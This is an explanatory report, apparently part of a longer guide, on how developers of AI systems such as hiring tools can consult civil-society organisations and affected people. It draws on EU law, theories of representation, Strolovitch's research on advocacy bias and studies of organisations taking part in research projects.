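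| What mistakes do they make when correcting their data? | Applicants | Test with a prototype |
| What share would accept automated sorting? | Applicants | Survey of a random sample |

Questions of law are the easiest to assign, since they call for expertise that few applicants have.

Whether to build the tool is a harder question. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (Hollanek, Pi and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that requires developers to justify using AI before they design anything. They have to define the problem and consider whether injustice contributes to it, compare AI with existing practice, and summarise past criticisms and incidents. An organisation can help with all of this before there is a prototype for applicants to try. The toolkit also gives examples of companies that decided against AI, including one that gave up on a recommendation engine for a gambling product.

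Bondre's example of Danish job centres shows why it helps to ask early. Data scientists assumed that they should build software to profile unemployed people, while caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions within the organisation. Like charity staff, the caseworkers had broad experience, but they were municipal employees, and the unemployed people might have named a third problem. An organisation can give good reasons against a system, but it can't tell the team how many affected people would want it anyway. Its independence also matters, because Bondre points out that projects funded to deliver technology find it hard to conclude that they shouldn't deliver it, and a charity paid from the same grant may have the same difficulty.

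Researchers have to test comprehension on the people who will read the text. Applicants might take "Longlist" as encouragement or as a polite refusal, and a caseworker who has explained such terms for years will struggle to guess how a first-time reader understands them. Asking affected people for their opinion isn't enough to establish how they behave or what mistakes they make. The fraud analysts described earlier felt surer of their decisions when they saw explanations, but did not decide better. A charity has even less evidence of such mistakes, because people don't report the ones they never notice.

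Preferences are easy to get wrong because a spokesperson gives one answer for a group whose members want different things. If a spokesperson says "applicants want an explanation", that could be true of 55% of them or of 95%, and at 55% the team might do better to make the explanation optional. An organisation that has recently surveyed its members can give a proportion, but then the evidence is the survey, which describes only members.

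Many questions need to be split between organisations and affected people. For example, whether rejected applicants would use an appeal procedure depends on what rights they have, what has stopped people from complaining before, and whether they understand the form. An organisation can answer the first two parts, but researchers need to test the form with applicants to answer the third.

Simulated users are another substitute. A researcher can instruct an LLM to answer as a 55-year-old warehouse worker whose application failed, and collect a thousand answers in an afternoon. Delgado and colleagues noted in 2023 that some researchers already treated such output as a proxy for human experience. It may help a team spot a confusing question before real participants see it. But the team has to ask real applicants to find out whether the simulated answers resemble theirs. The MyScholarQA study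 gives reason for caution, because LLM judges in it predicted users' ratings no better than a constant guess. Newer models may do better, but they would still have no clients or members, so they can't replace what an organisation learns from its cases.

### What case files can and can't show

Two invented examples illustrate what an organisation gains from seeing many cases, and what it can miss.

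Suppose a fault in a hiring tool affects 1% of applicants. The chance that one randomly chosen applicant does not have the problem is 1 − p, where p is 0.01. If the cases are independent, the chance that none of n applicants has it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of meeting the problem at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1% of applicants, a charity with 200 cases has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of including at least one person affected by it. A user study with 20 participants has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰). The study would have a chance similar to the charity's, about 88%, if the fault affected 10% of applicants.

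The charity's advantage shrinks if its cases are not independent. Suppose the 200 cases come from only 20 employers, and the fault depends entirely on how the employer set up the tool. The charity then effectively has 20 cases, and its chance of encountering a fault found at 1% of employers falls to 18%. Staff also have to recognise the problem. If they do so only half the time, the chance with 200 independent cases falls from 87% to 63%.

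The formula also assumes that the people who come to the charity are typical, which is often doubtful. In the second example, a tool affects 1,000 people, of whom 200 seek help from a charity. Of those 200 people, 10 experience a problem, compared with 110 of the other 800.

| | People | With the problem | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sought help | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Did not seek help | 800 | 110 | 13.75% |
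| Everyone affected | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |

In the example, the charity sees a rate of 5%, less than half the true rate of 12%, because only 8% of people with the problem sought help, compared with 22% of people without it. This could happen if the problem keeps people away. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them, for instance, have little reason to complain about it. If the problem instead drives people to the charity, its files will make the problem look more common than it is.

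More cases don't correct this. If the charity had 2,000 clients out of 10,000 affected people, and the pattern of help-seeking were the same, it would still see 5%. A random sample of 200 affected people would usually come within five percentage points of the true rate. A 20-person study would be too small to estimate the rate, even with randomly chosen participants.

In the second example, the charity saw the problem ten times, so its staff could have described it in detail and told the team what to look for. They would have been wrong only about how common it was, and a team that asked them to rank problems by frequency might have placed this one too low.

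### What European law accepts

European law allows organisations to speak for affected people in some procedures, but it seldom obliges anyone to ask either of them.

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include most hiring software. In *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act*, Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues (2025) compared the Act's binding articles with its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its reasons. Twelve recitals suggest some participation by people who use a system or are subject to it, and five of these go beyond informing them. In the articles, they found no binding duty to do more than inform people. Article 95 promotes participation, but only through voluntary codes of conduct. The OECD essay's claim that the Act "requires stakeholder involvement" is therefore mistaken, or at least overstated. Hollanek and colleagues also read the Act as leaving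 involvement optional.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers (organisations that use a high-risk system), mainly public bodies and private providers of public services, to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Recital 96 suggests that they could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil-society organisations, but the article itself doesn't mention consulting them. Many private employers that use hiring software fall outside Article 27. Article 26 still requires them to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and to tell applicants that such a system is involved in decisions about them.

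The assessment duty now applies from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (2026). The original date was August 2026. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments behind the delay mostly bought time. The Commission's draft questionnaire for the assessment is open for comment until 15 January 2027, so organisations can still request questions about consultation.

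A project that only does research may have no duties under the EU AI Act, which exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research. EU-funded projects still go through ethics review. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers their researchers a non-binding method for assessing effects on rights and has a section on participation.

Data protection law comes closer to a duty to consult, and it can apply to research. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whoever decides why and how to use personal data must carry out an impact assessment if the use is likely to put people at high risk. Paragraph 9 adds that, "where appropriate", they must seek "the views of data subjects or their representatives". Data subjects are the people the data describe, such as job applicants. Young calls the assessment an underused provision.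 Some practical tools include the consultation step. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, has a heading for the opinion of data subjects. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes changes to the GDPR that the Commission proposed in November 2025, so a team should check the current wording before relying on it.

The "or" in paragraph 9 means that a team can satisfy it by consulting representatives alone. That settles a legal question and leaves the question of evidence open, since a representative's view of whether applicants understand a label is no more reliable for being lawful. The paragraph also doesn't define who counts as a representative. A works council that employees elected is an easy case, and an anti-discrimination group that the research team picked itself is a harder one. (Disability-rights law is more specific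 about which organisations governments must consult.)

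## Choosing organisations and testing their claim to represent

European data protection law lets a team consult job applicants' "representatives" and leaves the team to work out who they are. Suppose the developers of a hiring tool are considering three organisations: a trade union of shop and warehouse workers, a charity that gives free advice to unemployed people, and a think tank that publishes research on algorithms and civil rights. Each would probably agree to take part and talk confidently about what applicants need. Political theorists have proposed several grounds on which an organisation might be entitled to speak for others, and the three organisations do well on different ones.

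### What could entitle an organisation to speak for others

Much of the modern debate starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which examines how people use the word "represent" and separates several senses of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists these senses and the standard each implies.

*Authorisation* is how a representative gets the position, for instance by winning an election. *Accountability* is what the people represented can do afterwards, such as voting the representative out or demanding an explanation. Neither gives a standard for how well a representative does the job, and a union officer can win every election while knowing nothing about applicants. Pitkin's other senses do set a standard. In *descriptive* representation, or likeness, a good representative shares the experiences or interests of the people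 represented. In *substantive* representation, or acting for others, a good representative serves their interests. (There is also *symbolic* representation, in which people accept somebody as standing for them, as many do with a king or queen.)

An organisation can do well on one of these and badly on another. A typical applicant may be bad at arguing for applicants, while a lawyer who has never been unemployed may be excellent at it. Theorists also disagree about what people's interests are. A think tank that campaigns to ban hiring software might serve applicants' interests by some objective standard, even if most applicants would prefer a quick automated answer to getting none from a person.

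Accountability is harder to arrange without elections. Jane Mansbridge, whose work the encyclopedia summarises, contrasts a "sanctions model", which relies on watching representatives and punishing bad ones, with a "selection model", which relies on choosing someone who already wants the same things. A representative chosen for shared aims should still explain what they did and, ideally, take questions from the people they represent. A charity, for example, could tell its clients what it plans to say to the researchers and invite them to disagree. In a research project, however, the developers choose the representative, and they may not know what applicants want.

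Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list seven ways to hold international bodies to account, including pressure from funders, courts, similar organisations and the press. An advice charity probably faces several of these, since it can lose a grant, be penalised for breaking charity law or get bad press. But it could satisfy its funders and the press for years without giving its clients any say. An organisation that calls itself accountable should therefore be able to name whom it is accountable to.

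Michael Saward pays less attention to procedures in *The Representative Claim* (2010). He argues that representation begins when someone claims to stand for other people before an audience, which can accept or reject the claim. One of his examples is the singer Bono, who said that he represented many people in Africa who had no voice, admitted that they hadn't asked him to, and hoped they were glad. Saward thinks anyone may make such a claim, but its legitimacy depends on whether the people it concerns accept it, under conditions in which they could hear about it and object. Sex workers' groups have objected to such claims in the dispute over anti-trafficking software.

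When a charity tells developers that it speaks for job seekers, the developers are the audience and the job seekers are usually absent. Another theorist, Andrew Rehfeld, defines a representative as someone whom the relevant audience accepts as one. By that definition, developers can make a charity the job seekers' representative just by inviting it. Saward's test is stricter because some job seekers would first have to know about the claim.

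Acceptance can also be circular. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* raises the problem that representatives may shape the preferences of the people they speak for, so that those preferences can't serve as an independent check on them. For example, a think tank might spend years warning the public about hiring algorithms, then cite a poll in which the public agrees. Even if the warning is correct, the poll is poor evidence that the think tank listened to the public.

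In "The Problem of Speaking for Others" (1991), Linda Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects how listeners understand the words and whether they believe them, so even a well-meaning privileged speaker can reinforce the habit of ignoring the people spoken for. In one of her examples, Native Canadian writers asked Anne Cameron, a white author who wrote first-person accounts of Native women's lives, to "move over". Alcoff still accepts speaking for others in some cases, because an influential person who stays silent also affects others. She asks would-be speakers to examine their motives and position, accept responsibility for what they say, and consider its likely effects.

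Here is how typical versions of the three candidates might do on these tests:

| Test | Workers' union | Advice charity | Think tank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authorisation | Members elect the officers, but most applicants aren't members | None; clients asked for advice and not for a spokesperson | None; a board appoints the director |
| Accountability | Members can vote officers out | Funders and regulators have power over it, clients very little | Funders and the press have some power over it |
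| Likeness | Officers have often done the members' jobs | Some advisers may have been unemployed | Staff are mostly researchers and lawyers |
| Acting for others | Bargains with employers | Helps individuals challenge rejections | Campaigns for laws that would cover every applicant |
| Acceptance (Saward) | Members can leave and stop paying | Unknown until someone asks the clients | Unlikely to be known, since few applicants have heard of it |
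| Effects of speaking (Alcoff) | Can bring members along to speak | May make clients look helpless, especially when raising money | May give developers a reason not to talk to applicants |

A real charity might have a board elected by its clients, which would change its column considerably. None of the typical candidates has a mandate from applicants in general. The think tank's weak results are a serious problem if it tells the developers that applicants would accept automated rejection, but they hardly matter if the developers only want legal advice.

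### Organisations of disabled people and organisations for them

Disability law turns some of these tests into a rule. Article 4(3) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires governments to consult and involve disabled people, "through their representative organizations", in decisions that concern them. In General Comment No. 7 (2018), the UN committee that monitors the convention explained that disabled people must lead, direct and govern an organisation for it to qualify, and that they should make up a clear majority of its members.

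The committee calls such bodies organisations *of* persons with disabilities. Organisations *for* persons with disabilities provide services or campaign on their behalf. The committee warns that these organisations may have a conflict of interest, because they can put their own purposes ahead of disabled people's rights. It wants governments to give priority to the views that disabled people express through their own organisations.

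Developers of a hiring tool that scores recorded video interviews might want to know how it would treat blind applicants. A large charity for blind people might have a research department and reply within a week, but it might also run a job placement service that depends on good relations with the employers who would buy the tool. An association run by blind people might have one part-time employee and take a month to reply. A government would have to give the association priority. That rule doesn't bind a private research team, but the charity has the same conflict of interest whoever consults it. A team that invites only the charity should at least know that many disabled people would not regard the charity as their representative.

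The distinction is harder to apply to some groups. The committee accepts that relatives' organisations can have a role, such as in supporting children or people with dementia. Job applicants seldom have an organisation of their own, and formal bodies can also leave them out. Renaissance Numérique's *AI Governance* (2025) reports that three organisations represent civil society on the committee that drafts European AI standards, one each for consumers, trade unions and environmental groups. An applicant who doesn't belong to a union would have trouble saying which of them represents her. An organisation *for* people may then be the only kind available, and a team can ask how many of its trustees and staff have been in the applicants' position.

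An organisation *of* disabled people can also be unrepresentative. If its active members are mostly graduates with office jobs, it may know a lot about software that screens applicants for management jobs but very little about the software used for cleaning jobs.

### Whose problems advocacy groups work on

The best-known evidence on that problem is in *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007), a book by the political scientist Dara Strolovitch on US groups that represent women, racial minorities and people on low incomes. She surveyed 286 national organisations in 2000 and interviewed officers at 40 groups.

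As Strolovitch explains in *Thinking Intersectionally about the Relationship between Economic and Political Power*, each organisation rated how active it had been on four policy issues, from 1 (not active) to 5 (very active). She chose the issues to suit the type of organisation, so that each would affect a different part of its *constituents*, the people it claims to represent. Here are the issues for two types:

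| Kind of issue | Women's organisations | Economic justice organisations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal: affects the whole population | Social Security | Social Security |
| Majority: affects constituents about equally | Violence against women | Welfare reform |
| Advantaged subgroup: affects a better-off minority of constituents | Affirmative action in higher education | Minimum wage |
| Disadvantaged subgroup: affects constituents with a further disadvantage | Welfare reform | Public funding for reproductive health services |

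Strolovitch found that a large majority of organisations were significantly less active on the issue affecting a disadvantaged subgroup than on issues affecting better-off constituents, even when the subgroup's issue affected more people. The pattern remained after Strolovitch allowed for other explanations.

The lowest score was for economic justice groups' work on public funding for reproductive health services. Only 8 of the 66 groups (12%) had done anything on the issue, and the average score was 1.16 out of 5. If the other 58 all scored 1, the eight active groups averaged only about 2.3 ((66 × 1.16 − 58) ÷ 8), so even they weren't very active. No other type of organisation scored as low on any of the survey's 22 issues.

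The interviews suggest why. One director of an economic justice group said it had done nothing on the issue because its focus was "economic questions", although low-income women are a large part of its constituency. Another said his group merely signed on to "other people's stuff". Strolovitch found that officers often expected another organisation to take care of such issues, or thought that gains for the wider group would trickle down. Reproductive rights groups did somewhat more about the funding, but put much more effort into other abortion issues. Low-income women therefore got little help from either kind of organisation, though both claimed to speak for them.

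If developers on a research project consult a women's group and an anti-poverty group, each group could easily assume that the other represents women who apply for low-paid jobs.

In *Do Interest Groups Represent the Disadvantaged?* (2006), Strolovitch reports that interest-group officers sincerely wanted to represent their disadvantaged constituents but described those constituents' issues as narrow. They described the issues of advantaged subgroups as if these affected most members.

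The measure has weaknesses, because organisations rated themselves and one issue had to stand for a whole category. Public funding for reproductive health services includes abortion, so an anti-poverty group with religious allies might avoid the issue without neglecting poor women in other ways. However, activity on welfare reform reverses between the two columns, with women's groups far less active on it than on affirmative action, so an especially divisive issue is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

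Some organisations did better. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Can Advocacy Groups Speak for the Most Disadvantaged?*, a short summary of Strolovitch's research, describes four practices that she considers a partial remedy:

- special decision rules that move disadvantaged subgroups' issues up the agenda
- strong ties to state and local groups that are in closer touch with those subgroups
- staff and board members who come from the subgroups
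- efforts to show better-off constituents how their interests depend on those of the others

### Later studies

Most later research agrees. In *Intersectional Advocacy and Activism in Time and Under Stress*, Strolovitch cites about 20 works that found that organisations and movements give more attention to the advantaged members of marginalised groups. She adds that many organisations now say they take multiple disadvantages into account, and her paper examines whether their practice has changed. In her own 2007 follow-up survey, organisations were far more likely to say that work had become harder since 2000 on disadvantaged subgroups' issues than on other issues. This suggests that work on these issues is set back most when politics turns against a group.

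The bias also appears below the national level. *Consider the Context* (2015) reports Kathleen Marchetti's survey of 204 advocacy groups in 14 US states. In the LSE's *How interest group advocacy is shaped by state policy environments*, she writes that groups frequently neglect people with several disadvantages in favour of more mainstream priorities.

The main qualification comes from *Reliable Representatives* (Do, 2024), a draft paper on organisations that lobby for racial minorities in California. Do used more than 250,000 legislative documents from 21 years, which list the groups that supported or opposed each bill. The organisations took positions on issues affecting their disadvantaged members, such as women or the poor, about as often as on issues affecting elites. Do also estimated the organisations' policy preferences from these positions and compared them with survey answers from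 members of the same racial groups. The organisations' preferences were only minimally closer to those of better-off respondents.

Do argues that lawmakers listen to these organisations only if they seem to speak for the whole racial group. Neglecting its poorer members would damage the organisations' credibility, and their positions are on public record. If Do is right, a CSO might also be more careful when its advice to a research project is public.

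The two results may be compatible. Strolovitch found that groups often make only symbolic efforts for disadvantaged subgroups, and on a list of supporters, a group that signed a letter counts the same as one that lobbied for months. Do's study also counted only issues that reached the legislature, so it might miss an issue that every group ignored. But the California organisations may really represent these subgroups better. They are a particular kind of group in one state, and their records are more recent than Strolovitch's survey.

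Working with several organisations could help, depending on which ones. Strolovitch found that groups were somewhat more likely to form coalitions on disadvantaged subgroups' issues but put less effort into those coalitions. Dwidar (2025), who studied more than 1,700 coalitions in *Power to the Partners*, is more hopeful. Coalitions tended to succeed when they brought together organisations with different backgrounds and specialties and were set up for members to learn from each other. A research team that invites three similar digital-rights groups probably gains little from the second and third.

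### From lobbying to advising a research project

All these studies are about lobbying in the United States, and there seems to be no direct test of whether the same bias affects advice to AI research projects. One helpful difference is that a lobbying group has to decide which issues to spend its money on, while researchers choose what to ask their advisers. They can ask an anti-discrimination group about agency cleaners as easily as about graduate trainees, even if cleaners have never been on the group's agenda.

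An organisation's answer may still be poor. A group that has worked on graduate recruitment for ten years will have many cases about graduates but may be guessing about cleaners. Its staff may also present a problem that affects better-off applicants as one that affects everyone, as the officers Strolovitch studied did. Developers who hear that "applicants worry about career gaps" may not learn that the complaint came mostly from managers returning from parental leave.

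The closest evidence on advice comes from a 2019 study by English, which Do summarises. Women's organisations' written comments to US government agencies on proposed rules did mention women with additional disadvantages, but often neglected race, ethnicity, nationality and economic status. Writing a comment takes much less effort than a lobbying campaign, and adding a sentence about poorer women takes almost none. So the bias probably carries over to advice in a weaker form. Asking about particular subgroups by name should reduce it further, at least for subgroups the organisation's staff know something about.

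### Who pays the organisation

An organisation's donors and the people it speaks for may want different things. Dwidar writes that social and economic justice groups depend on patrons and paying members and have to respond to their preferences, even when these conflict with the organisation's own. Marchetti similarly argues that groups usually benefit from catering to people who can contribute resources. Membership can be a misleading guide to whom a group represents, because someone who pays $50 a year to support an anti-poverty group may never have been poor.

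Dependence can also keep an organisation quiet. US law lets charities that provide services lobby within limits, but Jeffrey Berry and David Arons found that many lobby much less than the law permits because they fear losing their tax status. A charity might also hold back if its largest funder is a city that plans to buy the hiring tool.

Technology companies fund many of the groups that an AI project is likely to approach. Researchers at Stanford compiled a database of 130 non-commercial organisations that work on "safe", "responsible", "trustworthy" or "ethical" AI. Renaissance Numérique reports that Google, Microsoft and IBM are among their 20 most common funders, along with large foundations. It also says that 21 of the organisations use money from Silicon Valley billionaires to promote *longtermism*, the view that humanity's long-run future should have priority. It complains that this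 draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination.

A list of funders doesn't prove that money changed anyone's opinion. Donors may choose groups that already agree with them, as in Mansbridge's selection model, and the groups' staff can be sincere. Either way, the effect on a research project may be much the same. If companies mainly fund groups that want to improve hiring software, developers looking for a partner will find many of those and few that want to abolish it.

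The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to prioritise reports of illegal content from "trusted flaggers". An organisation can get that status only if it is independent of any provider of online platforms. No similar rule covers organisations that advise AI research projects, so the team has to check their independence itself.

Public money isn't necessarily safer. Renaissance Numérique notes that some governments try to interfere in the work of organisations they fund, and that European Commission grants bring burdensome requirements. Money for general running costs is also fairly rare, because many funders prefer to pay for specific projects. An organisation may therefore come to depend on the research project itself for income. A €40,000 contract would be trivial to a large union but a fifth of the income of a charity that raises €200,000 a year.

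### Questions for a candidate organisation

Researchers can learn most of this from a short conversation with an organisation before inviting it. Some of it is also in the annual reports that many charities have to publish.

1. **Who chose your leaders, and who could remove them?** This covers Pitkin's authorisation and accountability. If the answer is an election, ask how many people voted.
2. **Do the people you speak for know that you do, and how could they object?** Saward's test depends on this. A charity that has never asked its clients could do so before the first workshop.
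3. **How many of your board members and staff have been in the position of the people affected?** Both the UN committee's rule and Strolovitch's list of good practices support this question. "One of our nine trustees" is a more useful answer than a diversity statement.
4. **Which applicants do you hear from least, and what did you do for them last year?** Ask for staff time or money, since the comparison of Strolovitch's and Do's results suggests that public positions can make a group look more active than it is.
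5. **Which problems do you leave to other organisations?** Then call those organisations and check that they are working on them. The economic justice groups would have failed this test on reproductive health.
6. **When you say "applicants", which applicants do you mean?** This is a question to repeat throughout the project, because staff may generalise from better-off people without noticing.
7. **Who provides most of your income, and does any funder sell or use software like ours?** A yes needn't rule the organisation out, but readers of the results should know about it.
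8. **Could you publicly criticise this project, or leave it, without getting into financial trouble?** A small charity may need to think about this before it signs anything.
9. **Who would answer our legal questions?** Fewer than a third of the organisations in Strolovitch's survey employed legal staff, so a campaigning group doesn't necessarily have a lawyer.

A team that uses these questions as pass-or-fail criteria will tend to pick organisations with professional staff and well-kept records, which EU-funded projects already favour. A volunteer-run group of unemployed people may have no annual report but answer the third question much better.

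### If nobody elected them

An unelected organisation can give disappointing answers about its claim to represent people and still be the best representative available. Widner, in an Emory University thesis, points out that nearly a third of the US population has no legal right to vote, including children, non-citizens and some people with felony convictions. They are unlikely to organise themselves, so advocacy groups provide much of the representation they get. Rejected job applicants can usually vote, but they have similar difficulty choosing a spokesperson.

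Refusing to hear from anyone without a mandate would also favour those who are already well organised. Strolovitch cites figures from Kay Schlozman and colleagues showing that, of nearly 12,000 organisations with representatives in Washington, over a third represent corporations. Labour unions, social welfare organisations, and groups for women, racial minorities and the poor each account for about 4% or less. If developers turned away an advice charity because nobody had elected it, they would still hear from the employers paying for the tool.

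This is a good argument for inviting the charity, but a weaker one for believing everything it says about applicants. Whether the charity is the best source available depends on the question and on who else the team could have asked. The developers can at least say precisely whose view they are reporting. "Advisers at a charity whose clients are mostly over 50 told us" is a narrower claim than "applicants told us", and the charity can defend it.

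## Agreeing the organisation's role, timing, pay and power

A charity that agrees to advise the developers of a hiring tool might help write the research plan, or it might comment once on a finished prototype. It would have far more influence in the first case, even with the same staff and knowledge. Its role depends largely on which terms the two sides settle before the work begins. Much of the evidence on such terms comes from outside AI. The main study is CONSIDER, an EU-funded project that examined civil-society organisations in research between 2012 and 2015.

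### How many projects worked with an organisation

The CONSIDER team surveyed coordinators of projects under the EU's Seventh Framework Programme (FP7), which funded research in all fields from 2007 to 2013. It also studied 33 research projects in depth, 20 of them EU-funded, and interviewed 107 coordinators, researchers, funders and staff of civil-society organisations (CSOs). The project's *Final Report Summary* reports that 21% of FP7 projects worked with at least one CSO, though it also describes the share as about one in four.

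Even 21% is too high by the team's own definition of a CSO. Contamin, Legris and Spruyt (2017), in *La participation de la société civile à la recherche en matière d'environnement*, analysed the CONSIDER survey and checked which organisations the coordinators had in mind. Many were trade associations, state bodies or universities, and one was an EU directorate. Only 45% of the projects that reported a CSO really had one, so the share is about 9% (0.21 × 0.45). The true figure is probably lower, because coordinators who had worked with a CSO were more likely to answer a survey about CSOs.

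Published accounts also disagree about the size of the survey. Legris Revel (2014), in *Are Civil Society Organisations Doing Research?*, gives a third version.

| Account | Sent to | Complete replies | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CONSIDER project | 17,032 coordinators | 2,959 | 17% |
| Legris Revel | 14,000 coordinators | 2,959 | 21% |
| Contamin and colleagues | 9,297 projects | 2,855 | 31% |

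The accounts give nearly the same number of replies, so they differ mainly in what they count as sent. The larger figures may include several contacts for the same project, though none of the accounts explains the difference. In every account, more than two thirds of those contacted didn't answer. The data are also over ten years old, cover everything from biochemistry to textiles, and predate two further EU research programmes. This makes the data a poor guide to how many AI projects work with a CSO today.

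The coordinators' reasons may be less dated. Among those without a CSO, 46% said nobody had asked them to include one and 28% said they hadn't thought of it. Only 4% worried about the scientific validity of their work. Among those who did include a CSO, the second most common reason was that the funding call required it. Funders can evidently get organisations into projects, but one coordinator admitted mainly wanting to tick the box.

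### Which organisations got in

The CSOs that took part were often already close to academic research. Contamin and colleagues found that half of the main CSO participants had a doctorate, compared with 62% of the project coordinators, and that median research experience was 19 years in both groups. One CSO member thought nobody would have listened to someone without a doctorate.

Money and paperwork kept other organisations out. Partners in an EU project might have to advance 30% of their share of the budget from their own funds and wait to be repaid. A charity with a €40,000 share and a yearly income of €200,000 would have to advance €12,000, or 6% of its income. Partners also had to produce detailed accounts and usually had to work in English. Some organisations chose to be subcontractors instead, so they were paid for fixed tasks but had fewer of the benefits of being a partner.

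In a project on plant materials for industry, both the coordinator and the CSOs influenced which organisations became partners. Only one of the more than 20 partners was a CSO. It specialised in environmental research and joined because one of its members had helped to write the proposal. The coordinator had first considered more militant groups but was advised against them. A large environmental organisation withdrew as a partner shortly before the deadline and instead joined an expert committee that gave its views once a year. The coordinator complained that the organisation's representative repeated the same message at every meeting.

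The CONSIDER project team concluded that EU research favours professional organisations over grassroots ones. They saw this as a dilemma, because professional staff can cope with its procedures, but civil society is valuable partly because it includes people who oppose the authorities. A research project on automated hiring that recruits partners in the usual way may never hear from the groups that dislike the technology most.

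### Six types of project

The CONSIDER team sorted its 33 cases by how closely the CSO works with the other partners and by what it contributes to the research. A *distant* CSO sits on an advisory board or works as a subcontractor, a *balanced* one is a partner with a clear voice, and in a *CSO-driven* project the organisation leads. A *focused* contribution is a well-defined task, such as spreading the results, while a *transformative* one affects the research itself, for instance by redefining the problem or the method.

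Together these give six types. The examples below are invented and all concern the hiring tool.

| Type | Example | Main difficulty, according to CONSIDER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distant, focused | A charity on the advisory board comments yearly on how the tool words rejections | Keeping the CSO involved when partners think its part unimportant |
| Distant, transformative | An adviser points out that the data omit people who gave up halfway, and the team redefines the problem | Using the CSO's ideas while limiting its influence on the scientific agenda |
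| Balanced, focused | A charity is a paid partner and runs the tests with applicants | Fitting the CSO into a limited part of the project |
| Balanced, transformative | A charity and the developers jointly choose the research question and the fairness test | Bridging different professional habits |
| CSO-driven, focused | A union leads an audit of hiring tools but itself only collects complaints | Letting the CSO lead without giving it every role |
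| CSO-driven, transformative | A job seekers' association starts the project, hires researchers and shapes the method | Working within non-academic constraints, such as volunteers' free time |

Real projects don't always fit one type. The city of Amsterdam is developing a route planner for people with limited mobility. According to openresearch.amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, the team worked with disabled residents on the design, with help from Clientbelang, an interest group for people with disabilities. This seems closest to the balanced and focused type, but if Clientbelang also helped decide what the planner should do, its contribution was transformative.

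In the 15 environmental cases that Contamin and colleagues examined, the CSO most often joined after the researchers had designed the project. It then tested or validated results, passed them on to its members, or gave researchers access to places and data. Some researchers called such a CSO indispensable, yet it could decide very little. Equal partnerships were much rarer. In one, farmers' and bakers' associations worked with scientists to select seeds in the field. Some of the partners had known each other for years, and one farmer said they would leave if the project didn't suit them.

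### Where conflicts came from

The CONSIDER project team found that conflicts were more likely when the CSO had a smaller role. Projects in conflict typically had a single CSO, which the other partners didn't regard as strategic, and often planned its contribution for the end of the project. Joining early didn't guarantee influence, because some projects included a CSO from the start but kept it out of internal decisions.

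Contamin and colleagues report almost the opposite from the environmental cases, where a marginal role did not seem to cause conflict. Some CSOs preferred a small role because they wanted findings they could use to argue for policy reforms and had no time for a larger one. The results may be compatible, since the environmental cases are fewer than half of the 33 and an organisation can be disappointed without starting a dispute. It is also hard to tell from so few cases whether a small role causes conflict or whether researchers give small roles to organisations they already disagree with. A team can at least ask an organisation how large a role it wants.

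Inviting a second organisation may help too. A lone charity worker in a meeting of 20 researchers has nobody to confirm that a problem is common, and if that person falls ill, the project loses its only outside representative.

### What organisations say about AI partnerships

The closest evidence on AI is *Come to us first* (Lin, Karusala and colleagues, 2024), which reports interviews with 16 people about 14 "AI for social good" projects, such as predicting crop prices or sorting environmental complaints. The interviewees worked for non-profits, government agencies and international bodies, so the group is broader than CSOs. Many had expected a working product, but only two of the 14 projects reached deployment. The true rate may be lower, because the researchers found most of the projects through websites and reports, where projects with publicity and money are more likely to appear.

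Funders strongly influenced what the projects did. One organisation sent a technology company several ideas for a grant, and the company picked one that wasn't the organisation's priority. The grant paid for three months of help from a student team, which published a paper about its model, but nobody used the model. In another project, researchers had a year to track bees in Indian cities by computer vision, which was too short for such a difficult task. A third interviewee described building a humanitarian data platform that included everything the funder wanted to see, and warned that such a product "never works in the field".

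The interviewees still found value in projects that had fallen short, because they had learned something, made contacts or gained credibility from working with a well-known university. They may be sincere, but organisations that depend on grants also have reason to speak well of their partners, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that a project helped anyone.

Expectations differed within organisations as well. One interviewee wanted only a proof of concept, while colleagues expected a tool that would turn uploaded documents into a finished spreadsheet. A written agreement should therefore set out what the project will produce, who will be able to use it and who will maintain it.

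### A framework and two trials

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), itself a CSO, publishes guidance for developers who want to involve outsiders. Its *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025) draws on consultations with over 300 people and groups. The framework has three elements: a purpose that goes beyond the developer's own interest, a process that participants can trust, and a visible effect on the product. ECNL accepts representative organisations as proxies, but one expert it quotes recommends talking to the affected communities first, and to these organisations as well.

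ECNL tried out the framework with Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. They applied it to AI models that detect bullying and harassment, especially among teenagers. ECNL's *From theory to practice* (2025) describes five consultations between June 2024 and February 2025 with digital-rights specialists, advocates, content-moderation experts and young people. Both engineers and policy staff from Discord took part.

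It is unclear what Discord changed as a result. ECNL writes that starting early let its input influence several product areas, but doesn't name a specific change. Discord's *Designing safer player spaces with AI* lists lessons, including that teenage slang changes weekly and that friendly banter between players can look like abuse, but says the company is still reviewing how to use the findings.

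The other trial was with the city of Amsterdam, which was developing a "scan bike", a bicycle with a camera and software that recognises objects in the street. ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (2025) reports that 862 residents answered a survey, about 40 joined a focus group and 15, including critics of AI, worked on the design. The city then changed how long it keeps the data, and when, where and how often it scans. It also added lights and stickers so that people can tell what the bike is.

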